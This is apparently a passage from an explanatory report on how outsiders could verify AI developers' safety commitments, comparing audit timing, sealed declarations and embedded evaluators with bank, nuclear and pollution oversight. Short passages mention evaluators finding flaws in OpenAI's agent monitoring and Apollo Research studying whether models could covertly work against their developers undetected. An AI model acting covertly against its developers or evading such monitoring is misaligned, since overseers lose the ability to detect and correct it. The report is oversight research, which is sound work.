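- **Future jobs:** Evaluators would wait before joining a developer they had assessed. Certain senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.
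- **Familiarity:** Different evaluators would take turns, although each new one would have to learn the company's systems.
- **Publication:** The evaluator would control the text, and the company could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked.
- **Rechecking:** A separate body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest step, and Charnock and colleagues consider it particularly important because so few people have the necessary expertise. Banning everyone with ties to a developer would leave hardly anyone to do the work. But disclosure warns readers about the pressure and does little to reduce it.

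Rechecking auditors' work probably does more, for the same reason that outside checks encourage developers to admit lapses. Suppose a lenient report protects an auditor's $1 million contract, and losing accreditation would cost her $5 million. If she cares only about money, she gains by being lenient unless her chance of being caught is above 20%. Paying her from a common fund would remove much of her incentive to be lenient, provided the company also lost its power to choose her.

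### Why findings go out of date

An audit's findings about past events, such as a skipped test, stay true, but its findings about how well a safeguard works can become outdated because the company keeps changing the system around it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

An audit can become outdated even if the model itself doesn't change, because the company can give the model a new tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to a different version. At level 2 and above, auditors therefore check that the model they are testing is the one the company has deployed.

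Gomez and colleagues estimate that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. Even these can go out of date quickly at a growing company. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and teams formed after an audit may not follow the procedures the auditor checked.

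A favourable audit can therefore mislead readers about a company's later conduct. If an auditor correctly finds in January that a company tests every model before internal use, but the company stops doing so in February, a reader who relies on the finding in November will be wrong about nine months of the company's conduct. METR's findings at Anthropic can become outdated in the same way, because developers constantly change their monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

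## Scheduled, unannounced and continuous inspection

Permanent evaluators are the most expensive way to keep an audit's findings up to date. Inspectors can instead visit on fixed dates, on random dates, or after an event such as a cyberattack. Timing matters most for lapses that a developer can start and stop at will, because a developer that knows when inspectors are coming can stop them for the visit.

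| Timing | What starts the inspection | What the developer can prepare | Lapses most likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | The calendar | Documents, staff and conduct, for months beforehand | Those that stop before the visit and leave no record |
| Random dates | A draw that the developer doesn't control | Whatever it can change during the notice period | Short ones that end between visits and leave no record |
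| After an event | A release, an incident or a change to a system | Its account of the event, and often the day it reports it | Those with no trigger, or with one that the company misses or hides |
| Permanent presence | Evaluators choose what to examine | Limits on what they see and whom they meet | Those in areas that evaluators can't see or haven't reached |

Charnock and colleagues also describe ad hoc assessments, which happen only when both the developer and the evaluator want one. METR's first visit to Anthropic was an example. Like any review a company schedules for itself, an ad hoc visit can miss the periods that most need inspection.

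### Known dates and random dates

A hypothetical developer saves $1 million a month by skipping promised tests on its internal models. An inspector visits for one day a year and can see only whether the developer is running the tests that day. If it isn't, it loses $20 million. If she always comes in December, the developer can skip the tests from January to November, run them in December, and save $11 million a year at no risk.

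If she instead rolls a twelve-sided die each month and visits only when it shows a 12, she still makes one visit a year on average. But each month of skipped tests now costs the company an average of one-twelfth of $20 million, or about $1.67 million, which is more than it saves. Skipping the tests would save the company money only if the penalty were below $12 million.

The inspector has to keep rolling the die even in the month after a visit. If she picked one random month in each calendar year, a company she visited in March would know she wouldn't return until January. Economists call the chance of an event in the next moment its hazard rate, and the die keeps this rate constant.

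A drawback of random visits is that the gaps between them vary. With the die, there is a 35% chance of no visit in any given 12 months. If a lapse continues until someone finds it, a perfect inspection on a fixed yearly date finds it after six months on average and 12 at most. With the die, the average is 11.5 months, by the formula used earlier for reports, and one lapse in ten lasts more than 26 months. Fixed dates are therefore better for finding errors, which don't stop when an inspection is due, while random dates are better for deterring a company that plans around inspections.

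### When fixed dates do better

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, analysed how a regulator should time inspections of a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality, when costly inspections are the only way to learn the firm's quality. They conclude that the regulator should hold periodic reviews on fixed dates if it mainly wants information, because evenly spaced reviews keep its information from getting too old. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that the firm still has an incentive to maintain quality the day after a visit.

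In a 2018 version of the paper, Varas and colleagues describe a way to combine the two. The regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and randomly picks firms to inspect from the second list. For AI developers, this might mean leaving a company alone for three months after an inspection, then making it subject to random inspections again. The break would do little harm where neglect has lasting effects, as with staff training or the upkeep of a safety case. It would be a mistake for compute, because a company could take chips away from safety work the day after an inspection and return them three months later.

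The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. In theory, predictable dates suit work aimed at a breakthrough, such as a start-up's research, while random dates suit work that mainly prevents accidents. Most safety commitments exist to prevent accidents, which favours random dates.

Fixed inspection dates are also useful when a company has to report its own lapses. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who can verify compliance only at the moment of a costly visit, and who wants the company both to comply and to disclose when it doesn't. In the model, she gets the most compliance by inspecting regularly and suspending inspections while the company admits to a lapse. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, she saves effort by not examining a company that has already confessed.

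In both models, the inspector sees only what is happening during her visit. If she can also check reliable records, knowing the date helps the company much less, because in December she will see the 11 months without tests. A regulator with good records can therefore use fixed dates and find errors sooner, while one without them has to rely more on surprise.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

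American air-quality rules provide a test of monitoring on dates known in advance. The EPA limits fine particles in outdoor air and penalises counties that exceed the limits. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take readings only every sixth day, on a calendar it publishes a year ahead. It chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would cost more to administer.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to measure particle pollution near 1,193 sites where the air was monitored only one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the other five, about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

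Several comparisons suggest that the monitoring schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that took readings every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. When a one-in-six-day site shut down, the gap closed, mostly because pollution rose on the days when the site would have been running. People had apparently cut pollution on monitored days, not just moved it to other days.

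The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. Local governments seem to have played a part, since cities were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy.

A single developer could probably do this more easily than a county, where the air depends on thousands of drivers and factories. One executive can move a company's chips from one project to another. If outsiders measured the share of compute used for safety on days announced in advance, they should be most suspicious of a company whose figures stay just above the promised 20%.

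More frequent readings helped. At sites that took one every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou warns that this schedule still allows some gaming. In 1993, the EPA estimated that taking six times as many readings would only about double a site's annual cost, from about $21,000 with a reading every sixth day to $41,000 with daily readings.

A company can also avoid recording a bad result by not measuring when it expects one. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method to detect whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect air quality to worsen. The Acid Rain Program, a US emissions trading scheme for power stations, discourages such gaps. If a plant's data fall below a required level of completeness, the program fills in the missing values with the highest recent reading, according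 to an interview with Zou in Resources. An equivalent rule for AI developers would count every hour missing from the compute log as an hour not spent on safety.

### Sealed declarations and surprise visits

At some plants that make reactor fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines frequent self-reports with random inspections. The operator regularly submits declarations about its nuclear material to a secure "mailbox", where it can't change them later. Inspectors then arrive at random and at short notice to compare the material on site with the declarations, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them.

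A version for AI developers could work like this:

1. Every night, the developer sends an outside party a declaration of the day's chip-hours by project, along with the fingerprints of any new test records.
2. Every morning, a random draw decides whether inspectors will visit. With a one-in-60 chance each day, they come about six times a year.
3. On arrival, they look at what the chips are doing. Any job that started before midnight should appear in the latest declaration.
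4. They choose entries at random from the past 60 days and ask for the evidence behind them, such as a job's output, the model version or the full test record.
5. If the evidence contradicts an entry, the company has made a false statement as well as committing any underlying lapse.

Nightly declarations let the outsider know by the next morning if an honest developer misses a test deadline. The visits make lying risky. Suppose each visit has an 80% chance of exposing a false declaration while the evidence still exists. If a company hides a two-week lapse and has to keep its evidence for 60 days, a visit on any of 74 days could expose it. The overall chance of discovery is then about 63%, well above the 25% at which admitting a lapse became worthwhile in the earlier example.

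Without the stored evidence, only a visit during the two-week lapse could expose it. The chance of discovery would fall to 17%, and the company would be better off hiding the lapse. Six one-day visits on known dates would be even less effective, because the company could fit the whole lapse between two of them.

Preserving evidence is therefore a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear fuel. Uranium stays in the building, where inspectors can weigh it, but a used chip-hour leaves only the records the company saves. The company would have to keep job outputs, model versions and complete test records for at least the 60 days. To catch omissions, inspectors would also need an independent list of the company's data centres and the tests it must run. Neither side should be able to influence the draw, since otherwise a friendly inspector could warn the company.

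Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may need time before a visit to vet inspectors, provide secure laptops and arrange supervision, and that it might have to pause or change a large training run. The IAEA settles much of this in advance. A country approves individual inspectors beforehand, can send its own representatives to accompany them, and gives them access to agreed "strategic points" within a site. A developer could likewise clear a pool of inspectors months before a visit. With two hours' notice, it could then stop a job but couldn't change the previous night's declaration.

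No AI developer appears to have a system like this. The parts that handle test records are simple enough to try now, but compute logs would raise the familiar problem of deciding which projects count as safety work.

### Visits after an event

Some events can justify an unscheduled inspection. Charnock and colleagues list triggers that include a major increase in a model's capabilities, new tools or permissions for AI agents, a change in monitoring, a serious incident and the failure of a safety control. Because few people are qualified to inspect a frontier developer, it makes sense to send them where something has just changed.

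But like event-triggered reports, these visits often depend on the developer to notice and report the event. In the Medicare case, an inspector waiting for OpenAI's notice would have lost at least the first 54 days. The developer and the inspector may also disagree about whether an event is serious enough for a visit. Some triggers, such as an incident, may occur only after the harm is done.

Some events could trigger an inspection without the developer's help, such as a model's release, a complaint from a victim, a report from an employee or a missing nightly declaration. If a developer skipped a test on an internal model, the missing declaration might be the only trigger an outsider could see.

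### The case for staying permanently

The continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend keeps findings up to date. It also lets evaluators investigate an incident without first negotiating a contract, and check whether a repair worked. In a three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

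Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, including access to internal messages and meetings. The company would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators. The quarterly public reports would set out the evidence and list any recommendations the company had not yet carried out. The company would then publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts and its reasons for declining the others.

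Evaluators also need a way to report serious findings to someone who can act on them. They would first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person didn't resolve the problem, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body. For the most serious cases, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to go further, to a government body, but they expect this to be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary. Individual evaluators should also keep their legal rights as whistleblowers.

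Permanent presence doesn't guarantee quick detection. Suppose a resident team divides a company's commitments into ten areas and examines one each month. It returns to each area every ten months, so even if it never misses a lapse, a lapse goes undetected for five months on average, only one month less than with a perfect yearly audit. The team will do much better if it also receives live data or if employees bring it their concerns. If findings are published quarterly, the public learns of them about six and a half weeks later on average.

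### Costs and closeness

A developer that hosts resident evaluators has to provide offices, equipment and supervision for as long as they stay. The burden may be heavier for evaluation organisations, which have few qualified people and would have to take some away from testing new models. Resident evaluators will also overhear information unrelated to safety, such as product plans, and could later take that information to a competitor.

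Lawyers may worry more about what evaluators write down. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that Capital One hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. A developer that voluntarily lets evaluators in could create evidence for a lawsuit, a risk that a rival avoids by keeping them out. A law requiring all large developers to host evaluators would remove the rival's advantage.

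Evaluators who stay for years may also grow close to the developer's staff. They eat with the engineers whose work they judge, depend on them for help and may hope to be hired by the company. Where rotating evaluators isn't practical, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the findings be regularly reviewed by other staff of the evaluation organisation who don't work inside the company. They also want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties with the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

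The closeness can also affect the company's staff, who may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't read. A permanent team has more chance than a visiting one to notice this, and more time to earn the staff's trust.

### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access". He called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Anthropic partly fulfilled this commitment on October 15, when it said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams.

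According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on "risks, incidents and practices", but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are better than those of METR's summer pilot at OpenAI, under which METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not separately disclose OpenAI's redactions.

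Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If employees do, METR could hear about undocumented lapses.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could therefore block publication of an unfavourable review of its self-report, although it says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights later.

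### OpenAI's evaluators

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

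The agreements differ in scope. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will assess monitoring more broadly if the two sides agree on the scope. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

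Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would make it very hard for an employee to report a lapse quietly.

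OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

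OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points about a first attempt, and the assessments may well reveal dangerous behaviour that OpenAI has missed.

They are much less likely to find that a developer has broken a commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The table below separates checks of this kind from studies of models and safeguards.

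| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Does it cover compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Yes, in principle |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | No, only the quality of that chapter |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Covert behaviour by models, and whether safeguards would detect it | No |
| OpenAI | METR | Model behaviour in one training run; monitoring later, if agreed | No |
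| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Not directly, though it may notice weak or missing tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No |

Only METR's work at Anthropic is broad enough to include compliance, and nobody has announced a review there of each commitment in the company's framework. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could compare a developer's conduct with its framework and verify promises to limit training or the internal use of AI. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research would be a good first commitment to check. METR's team had been inside the company for about six weeks when Anthropic made that promise, and it may already have access to the systems that record when the wait starts and ends.

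## Evidence from banks, power stations and factories

AI developers have hosted embedded evaluators for less than a year, too short a time to compare what the evaluators find with what the companies report. Older industries have longer records. American banks send regulators detailed accounts every quarter, and government examiners usually visit them every 12 to 18 months. Because both methods cover the same banks, economists can compare how early each one reveals trouble.

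### Bank accounts and examiners' ratings

After visiting a bank, examiners rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (very likely to fail). In the 1980s regulators called this the CAMEL rating, after the five things examiners assessed: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how quickly the ratings become outdated.

Cole and Gunther ranked 9,880 banks in two ways as of the end of 1987. One ranking used each bank's latest rating, however old it was. The other used a formula based on seven figures from the bank's own accounts, including its capital, overdue loans and income. They had set the formula's weights using earlier bank failures. They then compared both rankings with the 244 banks that failed between April 1988 and March 1990.

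The table shows the share of these failures that occurred among the 10% of banks each ranking placed lowest. A random 10% of banks would include about 10% of the failures. Each row except the last also includes the banks in the row above it.

| Date of the figures behind the latest rating | Banks | Failures in the bottom 10% by rating | Failures in the bottom 10% by accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
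| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings no more than two quarters old did slightly better than the accounts. When Cole and Gunther added ratings from a quarter earlier, the accounts did better. In the journal version, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), they conclude that a rating becomes noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assign it.

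Part of this decline may reflect which banks had old ratings. In the early and mid-1980s, regulators cut back examinations most at small banks and at banks they believed to be sound, so a bank last rated in 1986 probably had a good rating, which would have given no warning if the bank later failed. But 95% of the failures in this group were in the bottom tenth when judged by their accounts, so the accounts did contain signs of trouble.

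Both rankings also produced many false alarms. When all 9,880 banks were ranked by their accounts, the bottom 10% (988 banks) included about 215 of the 244 failures, compared with about 181 when they were ranked by rating. The other roughly 773 banks in the bottom 10% by accounts survived the two years, more than three for every bank that failed. Some of them may have survived because regulators stepped in, so some of those warnings may have been right.

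### How long an examination stays useful

An old bank examination can still be useful after newer accounts have become the better guide, because examiners see things that accounts leave out, such as how well the bank controls its risks. In *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, Hirtle and Lopez (1999) measured how long this extra information stays useful.

Hirtle and Lopez tried to predict the ratings given in about 49,500 full bank examinations from 1989 to 1995. One formula relied mainly on the bank's latest accounts, and another also included the rating from the previous examination. They fitted both formulas to one year's examinations and tested them on the next year's.

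Including the previous rating improved the predictions until that rating was 18 to 36 months old. For banks that were already in trouble at the previous visit, it helped for only 9 to 18 months. In 1990, for example, among banks last examined within 18 months, the formula was right about 75% of the time with the previous rating and about 67% without it. For banks with older ratings, both versions were right about 40% of the time.

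This is compatible with Cole and Gunther's result. They asked whether a rating or a set of accounts was the better guide, while Hirtle and Lopez asked whether the last examination adds anything to what a regulator already knows from the accounts. Hirtle and Lopez also treat their figures as upper limits, since an examination that old gives the regulator no new information. They consider yearly examinations reasonable.

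Frontier developers change quickly, so they probably resemble troubled banks more than stable ones. If the comparison holds, an audit's general picture of a developer would be useful for at most 9 to 18 months.

### How examiners correct the accounts

The accounts' success in predicting failures is partly due to examiners, who helped to make the accounts accurate. Cole and Gunther were somewhat surprised that fresh ratings did not beat the accounts by more. They explain that examiners make banks recognise losses, which then appear in the accounts.

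Two later studies measured this effect using loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to be repaid. A larger provision lowers the bank's profit, so a weak bank has a reason to set aside too little. Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, compared the original versions of 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998 with the versions on file in May 2000. Any difference was a correction the bank had made after publication.

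Of the banks that examiners visited in the first quarter after the report, 6.3% later lowered the capital they had reported, compared with 2.8% of banks that had no examination that year. The share was 18.2% among banks whose ratings examiners lowered as a result of a first-quarter visit.

The contrast was sharper among banks that had looked healthy. Gunther and Moore (2000), in *Financial Statements and Reality*, studied only banks rated satisfactory before the report. Of those that examiners downgraded to problem status in the first quarter, 36% raised the loan-loss provision they had already reported, compared with 1.4% of those that passed a first-quarter examination. Among all the satisfactory banks that raised their provisions, the average provision more than doubled, from 0.42% of assets to 0.87%.

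Examiners might visit weak banks more often, and those banks might have corrected their accounts anyway, so Gunther and Moore used the examination calendar to isolate the effect of an examination. Regulators have to examine each bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and rating, so the date of a visit depends partly on the date of the last one. That earlier date gives a bank no obvious reason to correct its accounts. Using only this variation in timing, they found that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward correction to provisions by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. This is a large effect, because only 1% of the reports from satisfactory banks had such a correction.

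The studies probably understate how much examiners change what banks report. The late 1990s were a calm period for banks, and a bank can often put a correction into its next report without revising the old one. However, both studies assume that the examiners were right about the losses.

The 36% is close to the invented 40% of lapses that the earlier calculation assumed developers would leave out of every report. It can't replace that assumption, because it is the share of newly troubled banks that understated one figure, and some of them may have honestly misjudged their loans. These banks also knew an examiner would eventually check their figures. A developer that expects no such check has less reason to be accurate, so its reports could well be worse.

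Regulators also use the accounts to decide where to send examiners. Cole and Gunther describe how regulators bring forward visits to banks whose accounts are getting worse and assign their most experienced examiners to the troubled ones. An AI regulator with few inspectors could use developers' quarterly reports in the same way. It would still have to choose some visits at random, because otherwise a company could avoid inspectors by writing reassuring reports.

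### Why one day's figure can mislead

Banks' financial reports can also mislead even when every figure is true. Some figures, such as income, cover a whole period, but others, such as what a bank owns and owes, describe only the last day of the quarter. A bank can improve these single-day figures by acting just before that date, which bankers call window dressing. For example, it might use spare cash to repay short-term loans on March 30, report smaller debts on March 31 than it had for most of the quarter, and borrow the money again on April 1.

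A developer could do the same with compute. Suppose it has promised 20% of its compute to safety research, but provides 5% for the first 12 weeks of a quarter and 20% in the last week. If it has to report only the share on the last day, it can truthfully write 20%, although the average for the quarter is about 6%. To raise the average to 20% late in the quarter, it would have to give safety research all of its compute for about two weeks.

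The company should therefore report the chip-hours it used for safety during the quarter, divided by its total chip-hours. Averaging the 13 weekly percentages would be less accurate if the company was adding chips, because it would give too much weight to the weeks when the company had fewer chips.

If only single-day figures are available, the regulator could pick the day at random after the quarter ends, so the company cannot prepare for it.

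### Nuclear plants and Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined self-reports with inspections since 2000. It physically inspects plants and tracks numerical indicators of each plant's performance, according to *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Operators calculate the indicators themselves and submit them every quarter. The NRC gives each indicator a colour, from green for normal performance through white and yellow to red.

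Inspectors check some of the operators' figures. In 2002, NRC inspectors found two errors large enough to move an indicator across a threshold. At one plant, the operator had wrongly assessed the accuracy of some emergency notification forms, and correcting the data changed its indicator for emergency drills from green to white. At the other, inspectors questioned the operator's practice of not counting certain hours when emergency power was unavailable during monthly tests.

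Two such errors in a year is few for an industry with about 100 reactors, but the count leaves out errors that did not cross a threshold and dangers that no indicator measures. The dispute over emergency power resembles the arguments about AI commitments because it was about which hours to count.

That same year, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a much more serious problem, a large cavity in the head of the reactor vessel. The head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel, helps keep radioactive material inside. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten into the metal. In a letter to the operator, the NRC (2002) dated the first reports of the cavity to March 6–10.

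David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 the acid had left deposits so thick that staff could not see the metal underneath. He said the deposits alone should have raised an alarm, because the plant's design requirements did not allow them. He also accused the owner, FirstEnergy, of failing to report earlier signs of corrosion. If he is right about 1998, the deposits were visible more than three years before anyone discovered the cavity.

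The quarterly indicators had been in use for about two years by then. An operator can perform well in drills and keep its emergency generators ready while acid is damaging the reactor. Good results on measures like these would therefore have been no evidence that the vessel was sound, and reporting them more often would not have helped.

The NRC stations some of its own staff at every nuclear power plant, but inspectors did not prevent the damage. A task force that investigated the case concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the owner had failed to make sure safety problems received enough attention, and that the NRC had failed to bring together information it had or could have obtained. GAO wrote in a 2004 report that it and the NRC had already identified problems in the NRC's programmes that contributed to the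 incident.

Plant staff found the cavity while checking for cracked tubes, during a physical inspection that the NRC had allowed the plant to delay. Nobody was looking for damage on this scale because only two similar cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987.

This case applies to AI better than the indicators do. Engineers have standard ways to count unavailable generators, while AI developers have no agreed measure of how well they tested a model. But a developer, too, could report good results on familiar tests while overlooking a new kind of danger. Embedded evaluators might notice such a danger, provided someone combines their observations with what the company and other evaluators already know.

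### Hourly reports from Chinese power stations

Some self-reports are much more frequent than quarterly. According to the trade news site I-Connect007, China's environment ministry in 2007 required thousands of power stations to install pollution monitors on their chimneys and upload the readings to a public website every hour. The readings were self-reports, even though machines produced them, because the monitors belonged to the plants.

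*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the sulphur dioxide concentrations that coal plants reported from their chimneys with satellite measurements. After the July 2014 deadline for meeting tighter limits, the reported concentrations fell by 13.9%. The satellite measurements fell by only about half as much on average.

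The smaller decline does not prove that the plants falsified their readings, because a satellite measures sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, including factories and home heating. If power stations produced half the gas in an area and cut their emissions by 13.9%, while other sources did not change, the satellite would show a fall of about 7%, so a gap of this size could appear even if the plants reported honestly.

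The pattern across regions is more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that the two measures agreed less well where the limits had become much stricter, and plants there had the most to gain from low readings. Local differences in other pollution sources could explain some of this, but the gap near American air monitors was also widest in places at risk of breaking the limit.

Karplus and colleagues call for closer scrutiny of the data's quality. Their study shows that even hourly reporting can leave real doubt about whether a firm obeys a rule. It also shows that an imperfect outside record can help. The satellites could not measure each plant precisely, but their readings supported the claim that pollution had fallen and indicated where an inspector should look first.

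AI regulators have no record quite like this, but an estimate of total compute from power meters or satellite images could help them choose which company's logs to examine.

### How companies discover fraud

Employee fraud is also relevant, because the people responsible try to keep it out of internal reports and hide it from auditors. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

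Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds studied, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also reported that tips uncovered 43%. In the latest edition, internal audits ranked second. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips were almost three times as likely as internal audits to uncover a fraud, which means internal audits found about 15%. External audits ranked lower, so they found no more than that.

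A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. By the earlier formula, that is about as slow as a monthly check with a 6% chance of catching the fraud each time. The real chance is probably lower, because the survey leaves out frauds that nobody ever found.

These figures do not show that audits are a poor way to catch fraud. An ordinary financial audit checks whether a company's accounts are accurate overall, so it can miss a theft that is small relative to the company's size. Audits may also prevent some frauds, which the survey would not count.

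ACFE also finds that companies with anti-fraud controls, such as continuous data monitoring (software that checks for unusual transactions as they occur), detect fraud sooner and lose less. But this association doesn't show that the controls cause the difference. A company that pays for monitoring may also have better managers, stricter accountants or employees who are more willing to speak up, any of which could shorten a fraud.

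The result on tips supports protecting employees who report lapses, and it fits the two AI cases that employees exposed through journalists. But it may overstate how useful tips would be at an AI developer. A company usually wants to catch an employee who steals from it, whereas breaking a safety commitment can save it money or time, so an employee who reveals the breach may have to act against her employer's wishes.

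### What an AI regulator would still need

Banks offer the best of these comparisons because economists could test self-reports and examinations against the same failures at the same firms. But regulators had advantages with banks that they do not yet have with AI developers.

Every bank fills in the same quarterly form, which contains hundreds of figures defined by accounting rules. Cole and Gunther ranked banks, but a regulator could not similarly rank AI developers by the compute they use for safety until it had decided which projects count as safety work.

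Bank examiners, who examine problem banks about twice a year, also have legal power. If they find that a bank has set aside too little for bad loans, they normally make it set aside more. The evaluators now working inside AI companies cannot order a company to correct its reports.

The shortage of known failures would be the hardest to fix. According to Cole and Gunther, a formula like theirs typically needs 50 to 100 failures to produce accurate forecasts. They had 244 to test theirs on. But by 1994 only 11 American banks were failing a year, and they were unsure whether a formula based on the 1980s would still work. The seven alleged AI lapses described earlier happened in less than three years. At that rate, it would take almost two decades to reach 50, and by then the early ones would probably be a poor guide.

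Early American bank reports were much less useful than today's. Gunther and Moore recount that in the early 1800s some states required banks to file reports, but these contained only broad totals and nothing the directors did not want to disclose. In 1869, Congress gave a federal official the power to demand a full statement from national banks several times a year.

An AI regulator could immediately start keeping the original version of every self-report and each later correction. Gunther and Moore could measure what examiners changed only because they had both versions of the banks' accounts. With the same records for AI developers, and the dates of any audits, researchers could eventually find out how often an audit led a company to correct a report it had already filed.
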